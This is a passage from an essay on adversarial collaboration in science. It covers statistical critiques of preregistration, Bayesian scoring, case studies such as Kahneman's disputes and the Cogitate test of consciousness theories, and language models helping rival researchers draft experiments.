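Adversarial collaboration partly addresses this. If every side must approve any amendment, as in the blind-spot project, none can change the plan to suit itself. But Rubin's argument does not depend on selfish motives, and a change that everyone welcomes still adds a possible test. Writing out the alternatives beforehand, as AMPPS requires, helps more. If the agreement names both t-tests and the condition for switching, k is 2 and the false-alarm rate is at most about 10 per cent. Only unforeseen changes then remain a problem, although AI systems could make them more common by making re-analysis easier.

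Rubin shows that the long-run error rate is unknown, not that it is high. Student's and Welch's tests usually give similar answers, so the option to switch between them adds little to the rate. Daniël Lakens, a psychologist who defends preregistration, suggests repeating the analysis in other defensible ways to see whether the conclusion still holds. Rubin correctly objects that this still does not reveal the error rate, but most readers would be reassured if a conclusion held under every alternative a hostile co-author could suggest.

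Rubin's other argument is more favourable to joint research. Popper thought science could tolerate biased individuals because others with different biases would criticise them, which he called "the friendly-hostile cooperation of scientists". He required a severe test to pit a theory against an important rival that predicts something different, and the successful prediction to be improbable on background knowledge alone. He did not judge severity by error rates or by what researchers had privately planned. A well-designed joint test meets the first requirement but may fail the second. The example fails it because a reader undecided between A and B already gives the effect a probability of 0.55.

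### The Bayesian version

Rubin's objection to changed plans applies only to severity in Mayo's sense, and many Bayesians reject the premise behind that account. They hold that once the data exist, the evidence depends only on how probable each theory made those data, not on analyses researchers might have run on other data. Van Dongen and colleagues agree but still want severe tests, by which they mean tests designed so that the rival theories make specific and sharply different predictions.

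Locking the probabilities in advance avoids Rubin's problem only while those probabilities still apply. If the two sides replace a faulty measure halfway through, each must supply a probability for the new one. Anyone who has already seen the data can then choose a number that suits them, so the assumption is again unconstrained.

Van Dongen and colleagues use an invented trial of two treatments to show why specific predictions matter. A vague hypothesis predicts a success rate below 50 per cent for the first treatment and above 50 per cent for the second. A specific one predicts 20 to 30 per cent for the first and 70 to 80 per cent for the second. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any pair of rates. If 5 of 20 patients recover on the first treatment and 15 of 20 on the second, the data favour the specific hypothesis over this model by a factor of 16.5, and the vague one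 by only 3.9. With just four patients per treatment and the same proportions, the factor for the specific hypothesis is still 4.4. But the specific hypothesis loses support much faster if the data fall outside its ranges.

They also describe a way to judge a test before running it, by calculating how strong its evidence can be expected to be, for or against. The measure is the absolute value of the log likelihood ratio, averaged over the possible results and weighted by their probability. For A and B, this is 1.10 using natural logarithms. If the sides had chosen an easier experiment, to which A gave a probability of 0.6 and B gave 0.5, it would be only 0.20. A rule that only required the two sides to agree would allow both experiments, so an arbiter could use this figure to reject the second.

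Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023), in *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, apply this kind of reasoning to the whole protocol. They argue that adversarial collaborations focus too much on trying to falsify theories. They propose scoring every theory on a common scale of evidence and adding to the score as studies accumulate. This leaves room for experiments that are informative but not decisive.

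The blind-spot project plans to use their method. Its researchers will build a statistical model for each theory and give it a prior, a range of expected values weighted by plausibility, based on that theory's registered predictions. They will then estimate the probability of the observed data under each model. The logarithm of this probability is the model's score, and scores from independent experiments add up. If two experiments tested A against B with the same probabilities as before, and the effect appeared in only one of them, A would gain 0.98 on B in one experiment and lose 1.25 in the other. A would end 0.27 behind, which corresponds to a probability of 0.43 for A. Readers could see that B was slightly ahead even if neither side conceded.

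The method depends heavily on how the researchers turn words into priors. The three theories in the blind-spot project predicted the direction of an effect but not its size. Integrated information theory predicted that space would shrink. Active inference, which holds that the brain's internal models compensate for the gap, predicted no change on average. Neurorepresentationalism predicted either no change or a modest decrease. The researchers must decide how much shrinkage each theory allows, and the invented trial shows that the width of a prior can change the score severalfold. If they decide after the data are in, their choice is another free assumption, so the agreement should record the priors as numbers.

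Scoring doesn't remove the problem of theory C either. The protocol acknowledges that space near the blind spot might look larger, which none of the three theories predicted, and such a finding would be used to refine them. But the calculation would still rank one of the three first. A reader would need to compare them with a model that no theorist had entered, such as one that allowed shrinkage and expansion equally, to notice that all three had done badly.

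## Has it settled disputes between human researchers?

Adversarial collaboration has sometimes settled disputes between human researchers. Of the eight collaborations described here, two ended with both sides accepting the same answer to the question that had divided them. In three, the adversaries agreed on part of the answer, and in the other three they still disagreed on the main point. This sorting involves some judgment, because adversaries seldom say exactly which claims they have given up.

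### Disputes resolved

The clearest success concerned money and happiness. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. They had asked people yes-or-no questions about the previous day. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness keeps rising well beyond that income. He had used smartphones to ask more than 33,000 working adults, at random moments, to rate their feelings on a continuous scale.

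Kahneman and Killingsworth re-analysed the smartphone data together, with Mellers as arbiter, and published *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, subtitled "A conflict resolved", in 2023. They compared the unhappiest people at each income, then the moderately happy, and so on, rather than comparing averages. Among the unhappiest 15 to 20 per cent, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then stopped rising. Among happier people it kept rising, and in the happiest group it rose faster at high incomes. The paper also explained why the earlier studies had missed these differences. Killingsworth had used averages, while Kahneman and Deaton had asked questions that most people answered by saying they were happy, so the answers mainly distinguished degrees of unhappiness.

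This was not an agreed test in the full sense, because one side had already collected and analysed the data. But the two men had a hypothesis that the data could have contradicted. If the 2010 questions had measured unhappiness, the levelling off should have appeared among the least happy people, and it did.

Latham and Erez came almost as close to settling their dispute over goals. They planned two experiments, with two more if needed, and ran all four. Each directed two, and research assistants dealt with the participants. The experiments tested the differences between the two laboratories, such as how important the task seemed, whether people discussed goals in a group, and whether they had already chosen a goal of their own before receiving another. According to SIOP, both researchers concluded that "tell and sell" goals, which an experimenter assigns in a supportive way, work as well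 as goals that people help to set. Most of the other differences had little effect, or changed people's commitment without changing their performance.

Each of the three authors added a commentary to the paper, and some disagreements remained. Locke was struck by how many procedures could differ between two people supposedly studying the same thing. The authors also disclosed mistakes the experimenters had made, which is unusual in a journal article.

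In both disputes, the two sides had conflicting results that a difference in method could explain, so neither side had to accept that its original data were worthless.

### Disputes narrowed

The regret project produced a compromise between Kahneman's view that late regrets are wistful and Gilovich and Medvec's view that the pain of not having acted lingers. The three reported that people associated regrets about actions mainly with "hot" emotions such as anger, while they associated regrets about inaction with both wistful feelings, such as nostalgia, and despair. The researchers presented this result as partial support for each side, and Kahneman later said of it that "everyone was wrong". Both descriptions are fair, since each side had correctly described some regrets and overlooked others.

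The German study of campus speech, *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, also found support for both sides, but it took three experiments. In the first, 1,003 students read about fictional talks. The researchers varied whether the speaker's view was conservative or progressive, whether it was a professor's research or a journalist's opinion, whether it came with a policy recommendation and whether campus groups had criticised it.

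A conservative view raised support for cancelling the talk by 31 percentage points. The critics, who thought students cared mainly about academic standards and social harm, had predicted no difference. The proponents were also wrong to expect that students would treat opinion like research and ignore policy recommendations. Presenting opinion instead of research raised support for cancellation by 7 points, as did adding a policy recommendation. When a professor presented conservative research findings, with no recommendation and no complaints, 23 per cent of students would have cancelled the talk, slightly above the 20 per cent that the proponents had said in advance would be problematic.

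The critics could still argue that students reject conservative statements because they think the statements harm vulnerable groups. The team tested this auxiliary assumption. In the second experiment, information about specific harms raised support for cancelling a talk by only 4 points, whereas a conservative view raised it by 20. In the third, 1,233 students rated for themselves how harmful each statement was. Perceived harm accounted for 49 to 66 per cent of the effect of a conservative view, depending on the type of restriction, and the rest of the effect was also significant.

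The critics therefore recovered part of their position by testing their explanation, much as the second-experiment rule intends. This gain is less secure than the earlier results because the researchers could randomly assign statements to students, but not opinions about harm. A student may call a view harmful because they dislike it.

A third project, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), brought together supporters of three theories in an older argument about politics and rigid thinking. The first theory is that conservatives are more rigid than liberals, the second is that the two are about equally rigid, and the third is that people at both political extremes are more rigid than moderates.

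The adversaries first had to agree on how to measure rigidity. They listed 44 measures that other researchers had used, rated them separately and then met to remove any that at least one of them considered flawed. The only measure left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. Participants rated the accuracy of a political statement from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting it and rated it again. To avoid favouring either side, the team used paired statements, for instance that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. A moderator who had not helped to design the studies analysed the data.

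The two studies had 6,181 American participants in total. In the first, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less than moderates.

All the adversaries accepted these figures, but they had deliberately not agreed on how large a difference would matter, because they thought any cut-off would be arbitrary. They planned to interpret the results together instead. The paper acknowledged that supporters of either theory could see reasonably strong support for their view. If the team had decided beforehand to treat a gap of less than three points between liberals and conservatives as no gap, the cut-off would have been arbitrary, but it would have settled that comparison for the second theory in both studies.

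The team agreed that the data do not justify broad claims of a strong link between ideology and rigidity. They recommended asking when and where people are rigid rather than which side is more rigid. This narrows the dispute, but the measure they unanimously chose leaves part of it open. Much of the earlier evidence that conservatives are more rigid came from questionnaires about personality and thinking style, and Bowes and colleagues say their findings may not apply to those measures. A defender of that theory can therefore accept the new result and still rely on the older evidence.

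### Disputes left standing

The Linda study shows how the second-experiment rule can prolong a disagreement. The table gives the average estimates, out of 100 women like Linda, that Mellers and colleagues reported. The error occurs when the average for a combined phrase is significantly higher than the average for bank tellers.

| Category | First experiment (one filler item) | Hertwig's experiment (no fillers) | Kahneman's experiment (five fillers, ranked first) |
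|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Phrase with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Phrase with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Phrase with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, students made the error with "and are", as Kahneman had predicted, and also with "bank tellers who are feminists", which neither man had expected. But for James, the rebellious dropout, they didn't make the error with any phrase, even a plain "and". When Hertwig removed the filler items, students still made the error with "and" but not with his two clearer phrases, as he had predicted for the first experiment. When Kahneman added five fillers, the error returned with "and are", and this time appeared for James too.

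Each man therefore got the result he wanted from the experiment he had proposed. Kahneman's reasoning about the fillers is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their setting and in what students received for taking part, so the fillers may not explain the whole change.

The authors wrote that they had not agreed at the start, "nor do they agree now". They proposed judging such projects by whether the work produces surprising results, insightful discussion and new hypotheses to test. The study did well by that standard, which is much easier to meet than settling the dispute.

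In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study closely with 1,032 participants, about 258 in each of four conditions. They found the error again for Linda and no support for the idea that an ambiguous "and" causes it, which favours Kahneman over Hertwig on the wording. They found no error for James, however, so judging by resemblance does not reliably produce it.

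Kahneman's collaboration with the British economists Ian Bateman, Alistair Munro, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden ended in a similar way. They published it in 2005 as *Testing Competing Models of Loss Aversion*. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The economists thought buyers experience the money they spend as a loss. Kahneman thought they merely count it as something else they could have had.

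These views lead to different predictions. Suppose one person states the most they would pay for a box of chocolates, and another states how much cash they would find as attractive as a free box. The first amount should be lower on average if spending feels like a loss, and about equal to the second if it does not. The results broadly supported the economists. Yet in the same year Kahneman published another paper, with Nathan Novemsky, proposing that people are not generally loss averse about the money they spend on purchases.

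In the third unresolved case, the results clearly matched one side's prediction. Several experiments had found that people recall more words from a list if they first move their eyes from side to side, but others had failed to find this. In *The Effect of Horizontal Eye Movements on Free Recall* (2015), Dora Matzke and colleagues brought together proponents and sceptics of the effect. The two sides agreed on a design, recorded their expectations and published a detailed agreement before collecting any data. As the sceptics had expected, the eye movements did not improve recall.

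The sceptics suggested that questionable research practices might partly explain the earlier positive findings. The proponents replied with an analysis of the significance levels in the published studies, and argued that the effect did not merely reflect selective reporting. The agreement had worked as intended, and both sides accepted the experiment's result, but they still disagreed about whether the earlier experiments had found a real effect.

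### What participants report

The only systematic study of participants in these projects is a survey by Isch and colleagues, who contacted 87 people from 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects answered, including three arbiters.

When the researchers asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about ten participants (34 per cent) described some change, about seven (24 per cent) described none, and about twelve (41 per cent) gave an answer that the researchers classed as complicated. Some of the complicated answers described a better understanding of when each theory holds. One person rejected the question, saying that science is about theory and evidence and that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to it. One person who reported a change had discovered that their own team's choice of analysis had partly caused the conflict.

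No respondent said that the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. They considered three explanations: joint tests may rarely produce a clear winner, people whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer, or some respondents may have lost without recognising it.

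The survey cannot separate these explanations, partly because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration answered it. The members of one known project gave up on a joint paper and published separately, and other failed projects probably left no public trace. If, for every completed collaboration, another of the same size had collapsed without changing anyone's mind, the share of participants who changed their beliefs would be 17 per cent instead of 34. Nobody knows the real number of failures, and an adversary who sees early results going against their view has an obvious reason to leave.

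The same selection affects the survey's more positive findings. Of the 29 participants, 27 would take part in another adversarial collaboration, though nine of them only under particular conditions. None thought the work was lower in quality than their other research. People who had quit in frustration would probably have answered differently. Two of the three authors, Tetlock and Clark, also help to run the Pennsylvania project, so they have an interest in the method's success. They do discuss most of these limitations openly.

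The arbiters' accounts may be more reliable than the adversaries', because the arbiters had no theory to defend. One arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not yet justified doing so. In that arbiter's experience, the results tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

### Has the method failed if few minds change?

One could conclude from this record that the method does not work. Under the protocol, each side is supposed to name results that would change its mind, yet Kahneman kept his view of spending after the economists' prediction had done better. If researchers can negotiate for months, lose and keep their views, critics might achieve as much with an ordinary rebuttal, which takes less effort.

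Counting how many researchers change sides is a poor way to judge the method, because a single result often justifies only a modest change in belief. If a result favours one theory by a likelihood ratio of 8 to 3, for example, someone who was 95 per cent sure of the other theory should still be 88 per cent sure of it. The method fails in this respect only if people change their beliefs less than the predictions they locked in beforehand require. Isch and colleagues did not measure this, but they suggest surveying participants before and after a project, which would at least show how much each person's beliefs had changed.

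All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations gave what he called "messy and incoherent results", and in each one both sides made predictions that failed. He was disappointed at first, but later decided this was a good outcome, because an opponent's experiment can reveal a weakness that the theorist's own experiments would have missed. Since neither side was likely to concede, he thought it might be best for both to be wrong.

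The Linda study supports him to some extent. Neither man would have had much reason to test "who are" on his own, yet its failure was one of the more informative ones. Arbiters in the survey also noticed that the teams, working separately, would have chosen different methods and confidently reached contradictory conclusions. However, a failed prediction is useful only if it reveals something about the theory, and it may instead come from a poorly chosen measure. The Linda study raises this possibility for James. Students' average estimates for artists and Republicans were only 12 points apart, compared with 33.5 for feminists and bank tellers, which left less room for the error to appear.

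Kahneman also thought the audience mattered more than the adversaries. A theorist who keeps making excuses may not notice that the theory is deteriorating, but other scientists will. His example was behavioural priming, the field that produced the slow-walking study. The researchers never conceded, but he said everyone now knows that a graduate student should not stake a career on a priming study.

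That example shows that a field can abandon an idea while its leading supporters still believe it. But failed replications had discredited the priming studies, so the example is not evidence that adversarial collaboration helps. Kahneman had proposed that priming laboratories test one another's favourite results, and essentially none agreed. Supporting his claim about audiences would require evidence that readers learn more from a joint paper than from an exchange of critiques. The Linda replication is modest evidence for this, since Chandrashekar and colleagues could start from questions that both sides had already accepted.

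Kahneman's reading fits the record better than the claim of outright failure. The rigidity study gives readers good reason to doubt any strong general link between ideology and rigid thinking, whatever its authors still believe. The eye-movement study reported a clear negative result from a test that the effect's proponents helped design.

### Who agrees to take part

Both readings concern only disputes in which the rivals were willing to work together. In 2009, during a bitter dispute over unconscious prejudice, Tetlock and the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell argued that adversarial collaboration is most feasible where it is least needed. Rivals who respect each other, hold testable theories and accept the same standards of evidence can design a joint study fairly easily, but they might make progress without one. A joint study would be most useful between rivals who reject each other's methods,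 attack each other personally and have political allies who treat any concession as weakness, but they are the least likely to agree to one.

Much of the record fits this argument. Kahneman was friendly with Gilovich and Medvec before their collaboration. Participants in the survey commonly advised others to choose their adversaries carefully, and valued opponents who were respectful and curious. Kahneman once proposed a joint experiment to two former friends who had written an aggressive comment on his work. They refused, and one said a controversy would be more interesting. When he later worked with Gary Klein, a leading defender of expert intuition, colleagues on both sides objected.

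The studies of political rigidity and campus speech are partial exceptions, because both teams finished their work on heated political subjects. "Least needed" also goes too far if it means that friendly rivals would resolve their disputes anyway. Latham and Erez were friendly enough to work together, but they had to compare procedures in person to discover how differently they gave their instructions.

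Isch and colleagues suggest that when a theory's main defenders refuse to take part, organisers could recruit their less prominent collaborators. The Linda study came close to this arrangement, since Hertwig was a student and frequent co-author of Gerd Gigerenzer, who had published critiques of Kahneman's work for decades. Hertwig and Kahneman stayed on cordial terms after their project, but Gigerenzer continued his criticism. A substitute can make a joint test possible, but the theory's main defender has not promised to accept the result.

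## What happened when two theories of consciousness were put to a joint test?

The Cogitate study tested two theories of consciousness with the help of their own advocates, so it did not need substitutes. Stanislas Dehaene, the best-known advocate of global neuronal workspace theory, helped design it, as did Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend integrated information theory. The planning group first met in Seattle in 2018. Seven years later, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reported that each theory had failed a test its own supporters had endorsed, but neither camp gave up its theory.

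Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a major part. Each broadcast starts with a sudden burst of activity called ignition.

Integrated information theory, which the blind-spot project also tests, has a measure, called phi, of how much a network influences itself as a unified whole. The theory's supporters expect consciousness to lie where phi is highest. In the human brain, they think this is mainly the posterior cortex, at the back.

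### The design

Participants looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols, one at a time. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, participants watched for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. In that case, letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could separate brain activity that comes with seeing a picture from activity that comes with having to act on it. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people had consciously seen the irrelevant pictures too.

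The researchers recruited 256 people and recorded brain activity in three ways. They scanned 120 people with fMRI, which tracks blood flow and shows fairly precisely where activity occurs, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up magnetic fields and shows much more precisely when activity occurs. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. For the first two groups, the team tuned its analyses on a third of the usable data, registered the final versions and ran them on the remaining two-thirds, which had been held out. There was too little electrode data to divide this way.

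Ferrante and colleagues report that teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. But the consortium's website, ARC-COGITATE, lists Melanie Boly as both a proponent of integrated information theory and the head of one of the three sites that recorded from electrodes, so there was at least one exception.

Before the final analysis, the two sides and the neutral researchers had registered the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how they would interpret each outcome. They had also recorded how much each prediction mattered to each theory.

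### Where the brain represents a picture

To test the first prediction, the researchers trained software to identify what a person was looking at from their brain activity, a process called decoding. Workspace theory predicted that decoding would work in the prefrontal cortex. Integrated information theory predicted that it would work best in the posterior cortex, and that adding prefrontal activity would not help. A theory passed only if the software could decode both the category and the orientation of a picture.

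The software used electrode data to distinguish faces from objects more than 95 per cent of the time from posterior activity and about 70 per cent of the time from prefrontal activity, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It also identified which way a face was pointing about 95 per cent of the time from posterior activity, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Neither the electrodes nor fMRI showed information about orientation in the prefrontal cortex. The electrode data were between five and nine times more probable if that information was absent than if it was present, which is moderate evidence on the scale that van Dongen and colleagues reproduce. Accuracy with prefrontal MEG data was 35 per cent, barely better than guessing, and the signal may have leaked from further back in the brain.

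Adding prefrontal activity did not improve the decoding, so integrated information theory passed, although its supporters had not considered this prediction critical. Workspace theory passed for category but failed for orientation in two of the three methods.

### What happens while the picture stays on the screen

The second prediction was about timing. Integrated information theory predicted that activity in the posterior cortex would last as long as the experience. Workspace theory predicted a burst in the prefrontal cortex about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears, then a quiet period, then a second burst when the picture vanishes and the person becomes aware of a blank screen.

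Integrated information theory narrowly passed. Of 657 posterior electrodes, 25 recorded activity that tracked how long the picture was shown. Information about category persisted, which was enough because the registered rule required only one feature to persist. Information about face orientation faded after half a second, although participants could still see which way the face was pointing.

Workspace theory's main failure was in the prefrontal cortex. There, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair of bursts. Insensitive equipment probably doesn't explain this, because the same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas. A looser, unplanned search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but both came too early.

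### Which regions synchronise

Some brain regions respond mainly to faces, and others mainly to objects. Integrated information theory predicted that both groups would stay synchronised with the early visual areas, which are also in the posterior cortex, for as long as the person saw the picture. Workspace theory predicted that they would instead synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex.

The preregistered measure, which compares the timing of rhythms in two brain regions, supported neither theory. The researchers found some synchronisation, but it was brief, in the wrong frequency range and mostly explained by the regions responding to the same picture. Ferrante and colleagues considered the lack of sustained synchronisation the most direct challenge to integrated information theory, whose supporters hold that a network's activity and connections determine what a person experiences.

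The evidence that synchronisation was absent is weaker than the evidence that the second burst was absent. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The electrode data favoured the absence of synchronisation by factors of 1.15 to 4.9, so some of this evidence is anecdotal on the same scale. The MEG data, which do not depend on where surgeons place electrodes, favoured absence by a factor of more than three.

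After the registered measure found nothing, the researchers added one that compares changes in signal strength and is less sensitive to noise. In the electrode data, this measure showed brief connections to the prefrontal cortex at the time workspace theory had predicted. The researchers labelled this analysis exploratory. But *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) counts the result on connections in favour of workspace theory and does not mention that the registered measure supported neither side. It let an unplanned test replace the agreed one, even though its co-authors include Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache, who had the most reason to remember what was agreed.

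### Why the criteria did not settle the verdict

The consortium published three discussions of the results, one by the neutral researchers and one by each side. The neutral researchers followed Lakatos in giving failed predictions more weight than successful ones, but they declined to name a winner and invited readers to judge the evidence themselves.

Dehaene did not accept that the missing second burst was a serious failure. In the paper's supplement, he argued that participants may never have consciously attended to the moment when the picture vanished, because it was always uninformative and irrelevant to their task. He also argued that prefrontal neurons with different preferences are mixed together, so an electrode that pools signals from tens of thousands of them would blur the details. He therefore gave the positive findings more weight than the negative ones, which was the opposite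 of the neutral researchers' policy.

The published protocol partly anticipated the first argument. In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) wrote that a burst was expected at the end of a picture "if this offset is consciously detected". The condition was in brackets, and the experiment did not measure whether it held. Ferrante and colleagues made the plausible assumption that people notice when a picture gives way to a blank screen. Asking participants would have made the ending relevant to the task, which the design was meant to avoid. Dehaene suggested a better test, in which the object disappears behind a screen, giving people a reason to attend. The 2001 protocol allows a losing side to propose this kind of follow-up.

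The prediction has since weakened. Gibbons and colleagues write that ignition at the end of a picture is "not a direct prediction" of workspace theory, and describe the theory's commitment to it as weak. They also write that ignition is followed by "active and sustained maintenance" of the content for as long as the person is conscious of it. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 protocol, in which activity could return to baseline while the experience continued. None of the new criteria for workspace theory tests this change.

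*GNW theoretical framework*, a later reply on behalf of workspace theory, lists several confirmed predictions, including the first burst and its independence from the task. It adds that the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every picture was clearly visible. This is true, but Dehaene knew it when he endorsed the design. The protocol included a second experiment to test those predictions, in which people would miss some pictures because their attention was elsewhere, and called for judging the theories on both experiments together.

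Supporters of integrated information theory also defended their position. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* notes that proponents on both sides questioned the methods and interpretation, especially where the results went against them. They could do this even with a registered interpretation, because it could not specify how much a success on one prediction should offset a failure on another. Ferrante and colleagues call for a formal way of combining such results.

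### The open letter and later criticism

According to The New York Times (2025), the consortium presented its results in New York in June 2023 and submitted them to Nature. One of the reviewers was Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness. He objected that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction, and he posted his review online in August, before the paper was published.

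In September, Lau and others published an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that the theory might imply that even plants are slightly conscious, and that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Some of them expanded on this in Nature Neuroscience in 2025, and Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

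The criticism of the experiment is stronger than the charge of pseudoscience. Melloni and colleagues had described the theory's claim about the posterior cortex as an "auxiliary prediction", and nobody can currently calculate phi for a human brain. But the theory's supporters had named a result that would count against it, and the study then found that result. People who practise pseudoscience rarely take that risk. A critic could answer that the supporters risked only an auxiliary assumption, not the core of the theory.

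By autumn 2026, some of the criticism targeted the whole field. Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale, two senior consciousness researchers, argued in the journal Neuron that grand theories have contributed less than careful experiments. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports their complaint that Cogitate left both theories largely intact and that "predictions quietly evolve". Owen's example of progress is a brain scan of a patient who seemed to be in a vegetative state. When his team asked her to imagine playing tennis, her brain responded as a healthy person's would, which no grand theory had predicted.

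The neuroscientist Anil Seth views the exercise more favourably. He thinks it brought the theories into sharper focus, and told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". The weakened prediction about the end of a picture fits both views, because it makes clearer what workspace theorists are committed to but also commits them to less.

### The experiments still to come

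Neither the second Cogitate experiment nor the animal studies seem to have reported results by late 2026. As of July, ARC-COGITATE's *Publications* page listed three datasets from the first experiment but no findings from the second. Gibbons and colleagues published their plan in February and described the experiments as not yet done.

The animal studies could address some of the disputes. The researchers will record from individual neurons in macaques and mice, which should show whether larger electrodes blur the prefrontal signal, as Dehaene suggests. They will also disrupt the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in macaques and light-controlled silencing in mice. It would favour integrated information theory if the posterior cortex still carries information about what the animal sees or hears, and workspace theory if that information changes in macaques and weakens in mice.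 The team will collect data until one hypothesis is at least ten times better supported than the other. The researchers assume that the animals consciously perceive the stimuli, which critics may dispute.

### Tests at the edge of a theory

One theory is about broadcasting and the other is about integration, and either could be true of a brain laid out differently. Since the core theories don't make rival claims about the front and back of the brain, the researchers had to add assumptions to get opposing predictions. These assumptions covered where broadcasting or integration happens and what it looks like in a recording. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could respond to bad results by changing the location and keeping the core theory.

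INTREPID, the project behind the blind-spot experiment, is one of five joint projects on consciousness that the Templeton World Charity Foundation set up. It has the same difficulty with three theories. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that having to agree on one test for all three can push the test towards something peripheral, such as a particular neural response. Each theory's supporters may find it easy to accept a clear result on such a test because it puts little of their theory at risk.

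To address this, the project runs several experiments, each testing a central claim of one theory. The experiment for active inference uses an illusion in which a stationary target seems to vanish against a moving pattern. In one condition, participants then look towards where the target was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the display moves to reproduce the same input to the eye. Active inference predicts that the target will reappear sooner for people who move their eyes. If it does not, the result would count heavily against the theory. But the other two theories predict either no change or a change in the same direction, with less confidence, so a success would distinguish the three theories less clearly.

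The INTREPID researchers therefore ask readers to wait for the combined results of all the experiments, weighted by how confident each side was in its predictions beforehand. This is fair to theories that had to make predictions about questions they weren't designed to address. But it also means that a theory can fail the experiment designed around it and still come out ahead because of the others, so the weights need to be fixed as firmly as the predictions.

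A prediction that separates the two theories being tested can also be shared by other theories. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that a failed prediction in a joint test counts against "a class of prediction" rather than a theory. Some higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents that state to itself, also require visual content in the prefrontal cortex. The missing orientation information therefore counts against them as well as workspace theory.

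The two sides may also share an assumption that the test does not check. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, both members of the consortium, blame the field's impasse on the belief that waking experience is a continuous stream. Cogitate's second prediction depended on that belief, because both sides assumed that participants experienced each picture for as long as it was on the screen. If participants did not, sustained activity would be the wrong thing to look for.

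### The cost of testing theories in pairs

The number of competing theories also makes joint testing expensive and slow. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* puts the cost of such projects in the millions of dollars. Even 24 theories make 276 pairs, and if five projects ran at a time and each took seven years to compare one pair, testing every pair would take almost four centuries. Theorists can also revise their theories after each result, so a project may not eliminate any of them, and Cogitate eliminated none.

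Researchers don't need to test every pair of theories, however. Because theories share predictions, researchers could test the claims that divide the field most evenly. The overlap that Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige complain about would then reduce the number of tests needed. Cogitate's public datasets also let other theorists check their own predictions without paying for new scans. But those theorists can already read the main results, so they can no longer commit to predictions about them in advance.

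## How much of the protocol have AI systems already carried out?

By late 2026, AI systems had carried out most steps of the protocol in at least one project. They had drafted experiments for human rivals, acted as both rivals in a simulation, and run studies on paid participants without a researcher's help. But people still chose the questions and designed the most convincing test of a theory that AI agents had written.

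### AI as an assistant to human rivals

Language models had the smallest role in a dispute about how people perceive minorities. *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues, 2022) reported 12 experiments in which people overestimated how many members of a minority they had seen. In the most contested one, White Americans who looked at displays of Black and White faces overestimated the smaller group more when it was Black than when it was White. The researchers concluded that knowing a group is a minority in society affects how much people overestimate it.

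Later that year, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues objected in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* that the cause might be brightness. The original displays had a white background, against which darker faces stand out. When Gayet's team repeated the experiment with a black background, the difference reversed. They also found a similar pattern with plain light and dark grey discs, which have no social meaning.

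The other side did not change its view. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, a reply to different critics, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) still cited the contested experiment and a preregistered replication of it as evidence for that view.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter in the Linda dispute, then brought the two sides together. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues published the result in June 2026 as *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, with members of both camps among the 18 authors. Language models extracted the competing claims from the debate, organised them and drafted some experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' own communities.

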